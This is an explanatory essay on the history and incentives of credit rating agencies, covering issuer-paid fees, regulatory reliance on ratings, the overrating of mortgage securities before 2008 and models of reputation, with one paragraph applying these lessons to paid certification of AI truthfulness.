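# Credit rating agencies, issuer-paid ratings and what they imply for paid certification of AI truthfulness

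## What is a credit rating, and why do the rated parties pay for it?

A credit rating is a letter grade that a rating agency, usually a private company, gives a debt to tell lenders how likely they are to be repaid in full and on time. Most rated debts are bonds, which are tradable loans that companies, cities and governments sell to investors. The seller, called the issuer, pays interest until it returns the sum borrowed. Three agencies dominate the business: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Together they accounted for 95.1 percent of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019, according to *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022).

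For about sixty years the agencies sold their ratings to investors, an arrangement known as investor-pays. Around 1970 they began to charge the issuers, and issuer-pays is still the norm. Before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to securities made from American home loans, and many of those securities later failed. Many critics blame the fee that issuers pay. Others blame the agencies' statistical models or the laws that made ratings hard to do without, and issuer-pays also has defenders. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI developer might pay an outside firm to vouch for the truthfulness of its system.

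### What the letters mean

S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and so on, with pluses and minuses. Moody's equivalents for the top four grades are Aaa, Aa, A and Baa. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as investment grade, and lower-rated bonds are speculative, or "junk".

The grade is mainly a ranking, so AA bonds should default less often than BBB bonds. Richard Cantor and Frank Packer found in *The credit rating industry* (1994) that the agencies ranked default risk accurately, but that the meaning of a given letter changed over time and differed between agencies. Many buyers want a AAA rating to indicate something more absolute than a rank. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of the issuer-pays model, Mandel (2020) cites an S&P chart under which a AAA bond should survive a downturn as severe as the Great Depression.

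A rating agency can rank securities correctly by risk and still badly misjudge how likely they are to default. By Mandel's figures, 22 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's and S&P gave their highest grade in 2006 had defaulted by 2016, against 82 percent of those rated below investment grade. Mandel reasonably takes this as a sign that the ratings still carried information, but a default rate of about one in five is much higher than buyers of AAA bonds expect.

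A single default doesn't show whether a grade was wrong, because a grade is only a judgement of risk. Checking an agency's grades requires data on many bonds over many years. A quicker check is how often grades stay the same. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, reports that more than 99.3 percent of the securities it first rated AAA kept that grade over a one-year period, in data from 2011 to 2025. This is some evidence of care, but it is weaker than a record of repayment because the agency itself decides when a grade changes.

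A borrower knows more about its own finances than a lender does, and *Markets*, White's (2010) history of the industry, presents ratings as a remedy for that gap. Large lenders can investigate borrowers themselves, but smaller ones, White notes in a later article, may lack the expertise or lend too little to justify the work. Ratings also offer an economy of scale, as Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, because one careful analysis can serve thousands of buyers.

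Mandel adds that ratings let savers and regulators monitor fund managers as well as borrowers. American households and nonprofits directly held less than 7 percent of the roughly $14 trillion in corporate bonds in 2019. Most people who own bonds own them through a mutual fund, an insurer or a pension fund, and they cannot inspect its portfolio.

### Selling grades to investors

John Moody published the first ratings of securities in April 1909. He had sold his earlier business, which printed manuals of company accounts, after the Panic of 1907, and he needed a product that its new owners did not already have. His new book sorted nearly 1,300 railroad bonds into eleven grades, from Aaa to E. The grades were based mainly on a "factor of safety", the share of a railroad's earnings left after it had paid the interest on a bond and on every bond with a prior claim. The railroads paid nothing,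 and the book carried no advertisements.

No law referred to ratings in 1909, so any effect they had on the market must have come from the grades themselves. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, used this to run a test that is impossible with modern ratings. They found that yields, the returns investors demanded, rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points on bonds that Moody had graded lower than their market prices implied, compared with other bonds of the same grade. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrowed for rated bonds generally, a sign that traders worried less about dealing with someone better informed.

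Surprisingly, Moody had used almost no secret information. Published accounts and market yields explain more than 80 percent of the variation in the railroads' average grades. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that simple letter grades helped less expert investors use facts that were already available. They also caution that a rater can move prices and still be wrong. Even so, their result shows that people will pay for ratings, and act on them, when issuers pay no fee and no law requires their use.

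Competitors copied the idea: Poor's in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch by 1924. All of them sold to investors. (Poor's and Standard merged in 1941, hence the name.)

Regulators then began to use the grades in their rules. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them carry highly rated bonds at book value but required them to mark lower-rated ones down to market prices. A 1936 rule barred banks from buying securities that "recognized rating manuals" defined as "speculative", so an issuer whose bonds fell below investment grade lost the banks as customers, whatever the banks thought of the bonds. State insurance regulators later tied the amount of capital an insurer had to keep in reserve to the ratings of the bonds it held.

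### Why the issuers began to pay

*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of how ratings entered securities law, dates the change to issuer-paid ratings to a series of steps between 1968 and 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) reports that S&P did not make the switch for corporate bonds until July 1974, four years after Moody's. A US Securities and Exchange Commission document (SEC, 1977) describes how the finished arrangement worked for cities. The city or its lead underwriter (the bank that sells the bonds) requests and pays for a rating, which the underwriter then uses to sell the bonds.

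White lists several possible reasons why issuers pay and says that nobody has definitively established the answer. The most popular is free-riding. Ratings are easy to pass on, and by the late 1960s subscribers with photocopiers could copy the manuals for friends. Bush makes the fullest case for this explanation, arguing that copying deprived the agencies of revenue just as markets were becoming larger and more complex, and that subscriptions could not pay for the analysts they needed. Issuers could also supply confidential information that was not in their public accounts.

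Economic theory supports the free-riding explanation. Sangiorgi and Spatt trace the argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no reason to pay afterwards. They add that an agency paid by subscribers gains when market prices do not yet reflect what it knows, whereas an agency paid by issuers can publish to everyone at once. Cole and Cooley (2023) reach a compatible result with a formal model in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*. In their model, having investors pay is efficient if the agency can stop free-riding, but otherwise the market produces too few ratings.

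Evidence that photocopying cut the agencies' sales is missing. White says only that the firms may have feared losing sales, and Bush cites White for the photocopying claim. The claim that subscriptions no longer covered the cost of staff rests partly on Moody's own account. S&P faced the same photocopiers but waited four years longer than Moody's to charge corporate issuers, which looks more like a gradual decline than an emergency.

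Another explanation is that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened bond investors, so sound borrowers became willing to pay for someone to vouch for them. White objects that the same fright should have made investors more willing to pay too, which seems right. The first steps towards issuer fees also came before the bankruptcy. And the episode reflected badly on ratings, because a division of Moody's had rated Penn Central's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the collapse, although people in that division had known by 1969 that the railroad might fail.

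A better candidate is the issuers' own need for ratings. After 1936 a bond without a good rating was hard to sell to banks, and White suggests that the agencies were slow to notice how much this made a good rating worth to the issuer. Time's *Wall Street Assessing Gilt* describes borrowers carrying briefcases of balance sheets to the agencies before they had even registered a bond issue. A 2010 OECD document adds that ratings have a network effect, because one agency's ratings become more valuable to other investors, and so to issuers, as more investors use them. This explains why issuers would pay, but not why they began to do so around 1970, more than thirty years after the bank rule.

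White also suggests that markets in which either side can pay, such as newspapers funded by readers, advertisers or both, sometimes switch from one arrangement to the other by accident. On the present evidence, free-riding made it difficult to charge investors, regulation made it possible to charge issuers, and accident may explain much of the timing. With the new revenue, the agencies grew from a handful of analysts each to 800 at S&P and 560 at Moody's by 1995.

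### The 1975 designation

In 1975 the SEC, which regulates securities markets, rewrote its rule on how much capital broker-dealers must hold. Broker-dealers, which include the big investment banks, trade securities for clients and for themselves. When calculating its capital, a broker-dealer must count risky holdings at less than full value, a deduction called a haircut. The new rule tied the haircut on some securities to their ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs.

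White's explanation is that the SEC feared a bogus agency that would sell AAA grades to anyone who paid, but the archives show a messier process. The SEC's 1972 draft did not mention ratings. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already had a similar rule for its members, suggested them during public consultation. Of 151 letters, thirteen mentioned the agencies and nine called for their ratings to be mandatory. The SEC had just investigated Penn Central, and some of its staff objected that ratings were unreliable and preferred to rely on market prices. In the final text of June 1975, the SEC required ratings from two NRSROs but did not name any or say how a firm might qualify. It named Moody's, S&P and Fitch only in March 1976, in a letter to Lehman.

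Other regulators adopted the category. Pension regulators used ratings in the 1970s, and in the early 1990s the SEC applied NRSRO ratings to the short-term debt that money market funds may hold. The designation is still in use, and the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists an April 2026 staff report on NRSROs.

Frank Partnoy, a legal scholar, argues that these rules gave the agencies a regulatory licence, meaning that a rating has value because of what the rules let its holder do, regardless of how informative the rating is. Suppose an insurer may hold less capital against a AAA bond than against a BBB bond. A AAA grade then saves the insurer money even if the bond deserves a BBB, so the insurer, like the issuer, has a reason to want the higher grade. Partnoy concludes that ratings could become less informative without the agencies losing business.

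Richard Sylla, an economic historian, regards the 1975 rule as a minor detail and thinks that critics undervalue the agencies' analysts. The evidence from 1909 gives him some support, since ratings mattered before any rule required them, but it cannot show how much of their later value came from the law. Bernstein and colleagues think it is now impossible to separate the law's effect from that of the analysts' work.

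### Slicing a pool of mortgages

Most of the trouble before 2008 involved securities whose issuers were not established companies. These securities were produced by securitisation, in which a bank pools many loans and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. If the loans are home mortgages, the result is a residential mortgage-backed security, or RMBS. The bank, called the arranger, also chooses which agencies rate the securities.

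The claims are usually unequal. An arranger might divide a $100 million pool of mortgages into two slices, or tranches. The junior tranche, worth $20 million, absorbs losses first and pays a high rate of interest in return. The senior tranche, worth $80 million, loses nothing until losses exceed $20 million.

| Losses on the pool | Junior tranche loses | Senior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | nothing |
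| $20 million | $20 million (all of it) | nothing |
| $30 million | $20 million (all of it) | $10 million |

Suppose that borrowers owing 40 percent of the money default, and that selling their houses recovers half of what they owe. The pool loses $20 million, but the senior investors are still paid in full. An agency can therefore rate the senior tranche AAA even when few of the individual loans would deserve that rating. The rating is in effect a judgement that losses above 20 percent are extremely unlikely, and how unlikely they are depends heavily on whether borrowers tend to default together.

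It also depends on the size of the cushion, which the arranger can change by moving the line between the tranches. An ordinary company, such as a railroad, cannot easily change its earnings to suit a rating. If an agency will accept a cushion of $15 million instead of $20 million, the arranger has another $5 million of AAA securities to sell.

Arrangers could then repeat the process with a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security backed by a pool of other assets, often tranches of RMBS. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, notes that one CDO might hold as many as 200 mortgage-backed securities, each backed by perhaps thousands of loans. The arranger divided this pool into tranches too, and sought a AAA rating for the senior one. To check that rating independently, a buyer would have had to trace both layers back to the original mortgages.

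A certifier of AI truthfulness would face many of the same conditions as a credit rating agency. It would state that an AI system meets a set standard for not making false statements. Few users could test that for themselves, one good test could serve all of them, and once the result was public, none would have much reason to pay for it. The developer would have a reason to pay, because the certificate would help sell the system. If governments or hospitals could buy only certified systems, the certificate would also carry a regulatory licence. Mandel, who thinks issuer-pays works well, asks whether it might hold lessons for the safety certification of new products. If developers paid, the certifier's income would come from the companies it judges, as a rating agency's does under issuer-pays. How worrying that is depends on how far the fee, rather than the models or the rules, was responsible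 for how the agencies rated mortgage securities.

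## How did mortgage securities come to be overrated before 2008?

Most of what outsiders know about how mortgage securities were rated comes from three American investigations between 2007 and 2011, in which officials questioned the rating agencies' staff and read their files. SEC staff examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch and published their findings in July 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, reported in January 2011. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in April 2011, is the fullest account. It is better known as the Levin-Coburn report, after the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, Tom Coburn.

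### From loan pool to rating

In a memorandum for its April 2010 hearing, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2010) described the usual steps in rating a mortgage security. The arranger sent an agency data on the loans in the pool, often in a file called a loan tape, such as each borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

The agencies took these details on trust. In written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), Moody's lawyers confirmed that the company did no "due diligence" on the information it received for any type of rating. It relied on the issuer's liability under securities law and on the issuer's formal assurances about the loans. If a mortgage broker had invented a borrower's income, Moody's could therefore use the false figure in its rating without checking it.

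An analyst fed data on the loans into the agency's model, called M3 at Moody's and LEVELS at S&P. The model compared the loans with older ones, estimated how many borrowers would default and how much the pool would lose, and used those estimates to calculate how large a cushion the investment-grade tranches needed. Analysts did very little credit research beyond this and spent their time on the deal's legal structure and on discussions with the arranger.

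An agency's first loss estimate was often negotiable. In April 2007 an employee of SunTrust, a bank, complained to Moody's that Moody's loss estimates had risen sharply since its first indications, while every other agency on the deal had lowered its estimates. SunTrust was evidently comparing provisional estimates from several agencies, and most had already moved in its favour. An arranger that disliked an estimate could enlarge the cushion, change the loans in the pool, argue with the agency, or drop it. The SEC's examiners thought this freedom made the conflict of interest worse than it was for ordinary bonds. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, the arranger both designed the security and influenced which agencies were hired to rate it.

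Finally, the analyst took a recommendation to a committee of colleagues, who voted on it. The process took two to six weeks. At the height of the market, the fee ranged from $50,000 to more than $1 million, and an agency normally earned most of it only if the deal closed with its rating.

An agency that insisted on a larger cushion than its rivals could therefore do all the work and lose the fee. This happened to S&P in May 2004. Six of its analysts had worked through a national holiday in Japan on a mortgage deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho, but the deal went to Moody's. The arranger told S&P that its required cushion was at least 10 percent larger than Moody's. An S&P employee wrote to colleagues that the firm could not win this deal back but had to address the problem before the next ones.

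Mizuho's arranger was shopping for ratings, which means asking several agencies for a grade and buying only the most favourable. The S&P employee was considering what economists call catering, in which an agency loosens its standard to win or keep a client. Unlike catering, shopping can inflate the ratings that reach the market even if every agency is honest, because the arranger doesn't buy the strictest rating.

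### What a smaller cushion is worth

If the agency cuts its estimate of the worst plausible loss on the earlier $100 million pool from 20 percent to 12 percent, the AAA tranche grows from $80 million to $88 million. The loans and their chance of default are the same as before.

| Actual loss on the pool | AAA holders lose, with a $20 million cushion | AAA holders lose, with a $12 million cushion |
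|---|---|---|
| $10 million | nothing | nothing |
| $16 million | nothing | $4 million |
| $25 million | $5 million | $13 million |

The arranger gains most directly. It can now sell $8 million of securities at the low interest rate that AAA buyers accept. If those buyers want 5 percent a year and junior investors 9 percent, the deal pays out $320,000 less in interest each year, and the arranger can keep the difference or use it to outbid other banks for loans. The agency wins the fee. Mortgage lenders also gain because they can more easily sell risky loans.

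Some investors also liked the high ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz 2010) points out that CDO securities paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same grade. A bank or pension fund that had to hold highly rated assets could therefore earn more without breaking its rules, and it received the extra interest every year for taking on losses that might never come. In October 2007 Moody's chief credit officer wrote in an internal memorandum that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. When the losses came, they fell on people whose savings were in the AAA tranche, who had usually never heard of the deal.

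### Pressure on the analysts

A small number of banks brought most of the business. The SEC's examiners found only 22 arrangers in a sample of 642 subprime RMBS deals (subprime loans go to borrowers with poor credit records). An agency that displeased one of them risked losing fees on many later deals, including deals for other products. In August 2004 an S&P employee proposed a meeting to discuss loosening the criteria for CDOs of property assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals", and warned that an agency that lost a CDO would also lose the underlying securities.

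S&P's revenue from structured finance, which included RMBS and CDOs, tripled from $184 million in 2002 to $561 million in 2007, when it made up nearly half the firm's total. Managers at Moody's had numerical targets for market share. Its derivatives team, which rated CDOs, took 96 percent of its market in 2003, just above its target of 95 percent. The commercial mortgage team met its target of 75 percent, but its share had been 84 percent a year earlier. Brian Clarkson, the executive who reviewed the team's results, blamed the drop on competitors who had eased their standards. His view of competitors may be biased, but it does show that Moody's managers believed strictness had lost them business.

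Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's unit that rated subprime CDOs, told senators that managers had to explain missed deals even when their market share fell by only a few percentage points, and that they understood their jobs depended on market share. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, its CDO managers were asked by email whether a fall in market share from above 98 percent to 94 percent was any reason for concern.

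Arrangers could also get a difficult analyst replaced. Richard Michalek, a lawyer at Moody's who read deal documents closely, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch asked for someone else in 2001. Goldman Sachs later did the same while praising his thoroughness. Michalek's superior at the time confirmed his account. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran Moody's derivatives group, agreed that banks pressed for such changes. She said she had moved analysts to protect them from abusive bankers, but could not recall ever barring the banker instead. Either way, the remaining analysts could see that asking too many questions might get them moved.

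Rating staff were also short of time. Moody's rated 45 CDO deals in 2002 and more than 360 in 2006. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, a trade-press account, cites SEC figures showing that CDO staffing did not keep up with the number of deals at two of the three agencies. It also reports that two agencies issued some ratings while questions from the analysis were still open. The SEC also found that the agencies lacked comprehensive written procedures for rating these products. The D&O Diary's *SEC finds credit rating conflicts and shortcomings* (2008) adds that some rating staff took part in discussions about fees.

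Rushed analysts were more likely to make concessions, and one concession led to another. Moody's analysts would accept a temporary fix "for this deal only", and the same bank would then ask for it again on the next deal. One analyst worried that Credit Suisse was exploiting the light review its deals received and the growing number of precedents.

One example is a CDO named Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. In April 2007 UBS, the Swiss bank that arranged it, wanted to close the deal within ten days, and its banker would not model the cash flows as S&P's rules required. A senior S&P director saw no reason to tolerate this and added that such deals were "likely not to perform". The analysts continued. In their model, the BBB tranche failed by a hundredth of a percentage point, even without any stress test. After another day's work, an analyst found a mistake in the model that had made the result too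 harsh, and the tranche passed. S&P rated three of the nine tranches AAA and all but one investment grade. By January 2010 it had cut all nine to D, the grade for default.

The mistake may have been real. But an analyst with a closing date to meet will search a failing model for errors and leave a passing one alone. The errors that remain will therefore tend to favour the client, and ratings can drift upwards without anyone lying.

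The emails are strong evidence of pressure and of particular concessions, but weaker evidence of how many ratings the pressure changed, because the subcommittee picked them from millions of pages. One famous exchange is also less damning in full. In June 2007 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Moody's a higher fee for a CDO on the assumption that Moody's would seek "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The subcommittee first published only that part. The day before the hearing, it learned of a longer version in which Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees. Levin (2010) disclosed this in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*. The banker tried to link the rating to the fee, but the emails do not show that Moody's agreed.

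### Old data and old models

The rating agencies' models would have produced poor estimates even without pressure from bankers. They relied on data from past mortgages, which were mostly conventional loans with fixed interest rates. Newer mortgages often required no proof of income, or let borrowers pay so little each month that the debt grew. A former Moody's manager compared predicting their performance from the older loans to forecasting Hawaii's weather from a hundred years of observations in Antarctica. The limited data on subprime loans came mainly from the years after the mid-1990s, when house prices were rising and a borrower in trouble could usually sell or refinance.

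For CDOs, the critical assumption was how far the underlying securities would fail together. An agency could judge the risk of each security correctly and still get the CDO badly wrong. Suppose a CDO holds tranches from 100 mortgage pools, each tranche has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the senior investors lose money only if more than 25 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about four in a million, easily low enough for a AAA rating. If the tranches all fail or all survive together, because the same fall in house prices hits every pool, the chance is 10 percent.

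Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO ratings, told the subcommittee that the agency's model set the correlation between mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, compared with 30 for corporate bonds. In hindsight, he thought it should have been 80 or 90. The holdings were very similar. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, about 70 percent of the underlying securities were backed by home loans, and roughly three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

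The agencies were slow to adopt better data and models that were within reach. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. Gary Witt, a manager in its CDO group, worked nights and weekends on a better treatment of correlation because deals filled the working day, and in 2005 Moody's adopted only part of it. The agencies were not short of money, as their operating margins averaged 53 percent from 2000 to 2007.

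S&P also had a commercial reason to delay, because a stricter model would lose deals. In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a director in its mortgage research group, complained that a new version of LEVELS could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A figures to protect market share. (Alt-A loans are riskier than prime loans but safer than subprime ones.) When S&P tightened its mortgage model in July 2006, it required 40 percent more protection for BBB-rated subprime securities but did not apply the new standard to securities it had already rated. Moody's did the same after its own revisions, and in May 2007 it agreed to rate a list of unfinished Morgan Stanley deals by its old method.

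Inaccurate data is harder to blame for these decisions, because by mid-2006 S&P's own model implied that the cushions against losses on existing deals were too thin. Levin argued that retesting those deals would have led to downgrades and angered issuers, and investors even more. Investors therefore had as much reason as issuers to welcome the delay in retesting.

Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, gave the subcommittee a less familiar explanation. S&P already rated 92 percent or more of mortgage deals, so a better model would have cost money without bringing in more revenue. On this account the problem was a comfortable market position rather than competition for clients, but the two explanations are compatible, because a firm with 92 percent of a market has little to gain from accuracy and much to lose from strictness. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter,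 2010) also listed weak SEC oversight first among the causes. The law that took effect in 2007 gave the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their models.

### The downgrades

In July 2007, within days of each other, S&P downgraded 612 subprime securities with an original value of $7.3 billion and Moody's downgraded 399 worth $5.2 billion. New subprime securities became almost impossible to sell. On 30 January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 6,300 subprime RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities.

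Benmelech and Dlugosz counted downgrades across all the structured securities that Moody's rated. Moody's downgraded 885 tranches in 2006, 6,801 in 2007 and 29,545 in 2008 up to late September. Nearly a third of the 36,346 tranches downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had been AAA. Home loans backed 64 percent of the downgraded securities. The downgrades in 2008 were also unusually deep, averaging 5.6 steps on the rating scale, compared with 2.5 in 2006. AAA tranches were still downgraded at a lower rate than lower-rated ones, since they made up more than half of all the structured securities that Moody's rated.

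The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in its final report, counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's had rated Aaa between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 alone it awarded the grade to about 30 of them every working day. Different counts of what became of the top-rated securities give very different impressions:

| Securities | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities that Moody's rated Aaa in 2006 | 83 percent later downgraded | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission |
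| AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2006 | 93 percent cut to junk by early 2010 | Levin |
| AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2007 | 91 percent cut to junk by early 2010 | Levin |
| Mortgage securities given the top grade by Moody's and S&P in 2006 | 22 percent in default by 2016 | Mandel |

The figures are compatible. Levin's figures cover only subprime securities, which did worse than others. A downgrade is a forecast, and a security rated junk may still repay everyone. Mandel's default rate is the best guide to how many securities failed to pay what was owed, although an investor who had to sell after a downgrade could lose heavily on a security that later paid in full. By any of these measures, the original ratings were far too high. The subcommittee put the historical expected loss on AAA investments below 0.05 percent.

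### The agencies' own account

Nicolas Weill, who led the team that monitored Moody's mortgage ratings in 2007, defended the company before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). He mainly blamed the nationwide fall in house prices, which was faster and deeper than Moody's or others in the market had expected. He also said that lenders then tightened their standards so abruptly that stretched borrowers could not refinance, and that fraud by brokers, appraisers and borrowers made the losses worse. According to Weill, the 2006 loans at first performed much like those from 2000 and 2001, and Moody's could not see they were worse until it had data from the second quarter of 2007.

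Few forecasters expected house prices to fall so far everywhere at once. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, thought a nationwide plunge unlikely. But a AAA rating is supposed to hold even in unlikely conditions. By Weill's account, Moody's believed in early 2007 that the mortgage securities it had rated could withstand a downturn like those of the recent past. That is a much easier test than the Great Depression, which S&P's chart uses as the benchmark for a AAA bond.

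The agencies knew of the danger. Moody's chief executive testified that the firm had published warnings about mortgage risk since July 2003, and in September 2005 S&P asked in a report title who would be left "holding the bag" when house prices stopped rising. In February 2007 an S&P employee requesting more staff passed on a colleague's view that the ratings would not hold through the year.

The defence is weakest on fraud. Banks sent the authorities about 5,600 reports of suspected mortgage fraud in 2002 and about 35,000 in 2006. In August 2006, an S&P director called fraud in appraisals and lending "rampant". The subcommittee found that neither agency had adjusted its model to account for fraud.

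Moody's had a stronger argument when it compared mortgages with other loans. Its lawyers gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission the share of ratings that Moody's had downgraded within twelve months. In the sector that included subprime securities, the share rose from 1.7 percent in 2006 to 18.1 percent in 2007. For securities backed by car loans it was zero in both years, and for those backed by commercial mortgages it fell from 1.6 percent to 0.8 percent. Issuers paid for all of these ratings, so the fee alone cannot explain why one kind failed and the others held up. But the comparison doesn't rule out the fee as a cause, because car loans suffered no shock comparable to the fall in house prices, and an overly generous rating looks the same as a sound one until losses are large enough to reach the rated security.

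## Why did reputation and competition not keep ratings accurate?

Rating agencies routinely argued that fees didn't corrupt their ratings because they depended on their reputations. Investors pay attention to a rating only because they trust the agency behind it, they said, so an agency that sold inflated ratings would soon lose its business. Thomas McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said in 1995 that preserving the firm's track record was its "bread and butter". *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) quotes him, along with an equity analyst's report from June 2007, a month before the mass downgrades began, that S&P claimed to put reputation above revenue.

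*On Regulating Conflicts of Interest in the Credit Rating Industry* (Bai, 2010) gives the full argument for why reputation and competition should keep ratings accurate. Anyone can later compare an agency's grades with the defaults that followed. If the grades hold up, investors trust the agency and accept lower interest on the bonds it rates highly, so issuers will pay more for its grades. An agency that inflates a grade gains a fee now but loses more in future fees. Rivals can also expose it by publishing an unsolicited rating, which the issuer has neither requested nor paid for. Because American investors usually expected ratings from both Moody's and S&P, an issuer could not credibly threaten to leave either.

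Some evidence supported the argument. In a 2003 Federal Reserve paper that Bai describes, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison reasoned that an agency that favored its clients would be slow to downgrade the largest ones and those about to lose investment grade, for which a downgrade is especially costly. They measured slowness by how much of the fall in a bond's price came before the downgrade, and found that the agencies were quicker with these two groups than with others. In a separate survey, only 2.7 percent of rated issuers agreed that the issuer-pays model led agencies to assign high ratings to please them, though issuers are not neutral on this question.

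Covitz and Harrison studied corporate bonds, however, and two of the safeguards were much weaker for mortgage securities. An agency can rate a large company from its public accounts without the company's consent. But it needs the arranger's data to rate a pool of mortgages, so an arranger could block an unwelcome rating by withholding that data. Many structured deals also carried ratings from only two of the three big agencies, which left the arranger free to drop one.

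### When inflating a grade pays

Even a valuable reputation may not be worth protecting. Suppose that rating fees total 1 each year and that ratings cost nothing to produce. An honest agency wins 40 percent of the deals and a lax one wins them all, so an agency gains an extra 0.6 by inflating its grades for one year. If it values each year's profit at 0.9 of the previous year's, its future profit from honest work is worth 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...), or 3.6.

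If investors who catch the agency being dishonest never trust it again, honesty pays only when the chance of detection is at least 0.6 ÷ 3.6, about 17 percent. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Gain from inflating for one year | Future profit at risk | Chance of detection needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.6 | 3.6 | 17% |
| Fees four times as high, this year only | 2.4 | 3.6 | 67% |
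| Fees four times as high for good | 2.4 | 14.4 | 17% |
| Stronger rivals cut the honest agency's share to 20% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 44% |

A boom in fees increases the temptation to inflate ratings only if it is temporary. If the higher fees last, the agency's reputation becomes proportionally more valuable and the temptation is no stronger than before, as Becker and Milbourn also point out. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007. A manager who expected that to continue had more reason to protect the firm's reputation than one who suspected a bubble or planned to leave in a few years.

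The example treats reputation as something an agency either has or has lost. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, let it rise and fall. Their model has a single agency that rates complex products and also earns money from other business. Investors' trust in the agency depends on its record. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from the other business. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough. This can produce a cycle in which the agency builds trust with accurate ratings and then exploits that trust by issuing inflated ones.

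The agency with the best reputation may be the one most tempted to exploit it, which weakens the standard defence that reputation keeps ratings accurate. A trusted agency's grade is worth the most to an issuer, while one more honest rating adds little to an already excellent reputation. The condition about income also fits the years before the crisis, when S&P came to depend heavily on structured finance. Mathis and colleagues show that the share of subprime RMBS rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote, other things being equal. But a sincere but mistaken belief that house prices would keep rising could have produced the same trend.

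Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, give two more reasons why ratings are less accurate in booms. Few securities default, so errors stay hidden, and agencies must compete harder for skilled analysts. In their model, accuracy falls in a boom whether or not the agency has competitors.

### Investors who take grades at face value

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) offers a way to think about how likely an inflated rating is to be detected. In its model, a security is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default, with probability *p*. The agency correctly identifies which kind it is with probability *e*, which is between one half and one. It then shows its report to the issuer, who pays only if the issuer decides to publish it. No issuer pays to publish a bad report, so an agency that has privately concluded that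 a security is bad must either lose the fee or call the security good.

If the agency lies, investors find out only when the security really is bad and then defaults. The chance of that is *e* × *p*. Writing *R* for the future profit that the agency would lose, it inflates the grade whenever

fee > *e* × *p* × *R*.

If the agency is right 80 percent of the time and 10 percent of bad securities default, investors will catch only 8 percent of its lies. That is less than half of the 17 percent needed to keep the agency honest in the earlier example. If a boom halves the default rate, investors will catch 4 percent.

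Even this overstates the power of reputation, because Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admit is somewhat extreme. A real agency can say that nobody foresaw the losses, as Weill did for Moody's, and it may be partly right. Between 1994 and 2005, Moody's tended to follow S&P's upgrades but not its downgrades, according to work by André Güttler that Bai cites. If both agencies are too generous at the same time, investors learn little by comparing their ratings.

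The fee side of the inequality depends on who is buying. In the model, sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and discount its grades, while trusting investors take grades at face value and don't ask why a security has no grade. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer can charge for a security with a good grade, and the more it will pay the agency for that grade. Grade inflation is therefore more likely in a boom, when people have less reason to check, and for issuers that bring the agency a lot of business.

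Most buyers of CDOs were professionals, but Bolton and colleagues explain why professionals can behave like trusting investors, whatever they privately believe. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the fund's investments turn out has little reason to investigate them, and a rule that requires good ratings encourages the manager to look no further than the rating. Bai's evidence that naive investors are common is less helpful here. It is that about 65 percent of reportable corporate bond trades are worth less than $100,000, the usual mark of a retail trade, which shows little about mortgage securities or about where most of the money is.

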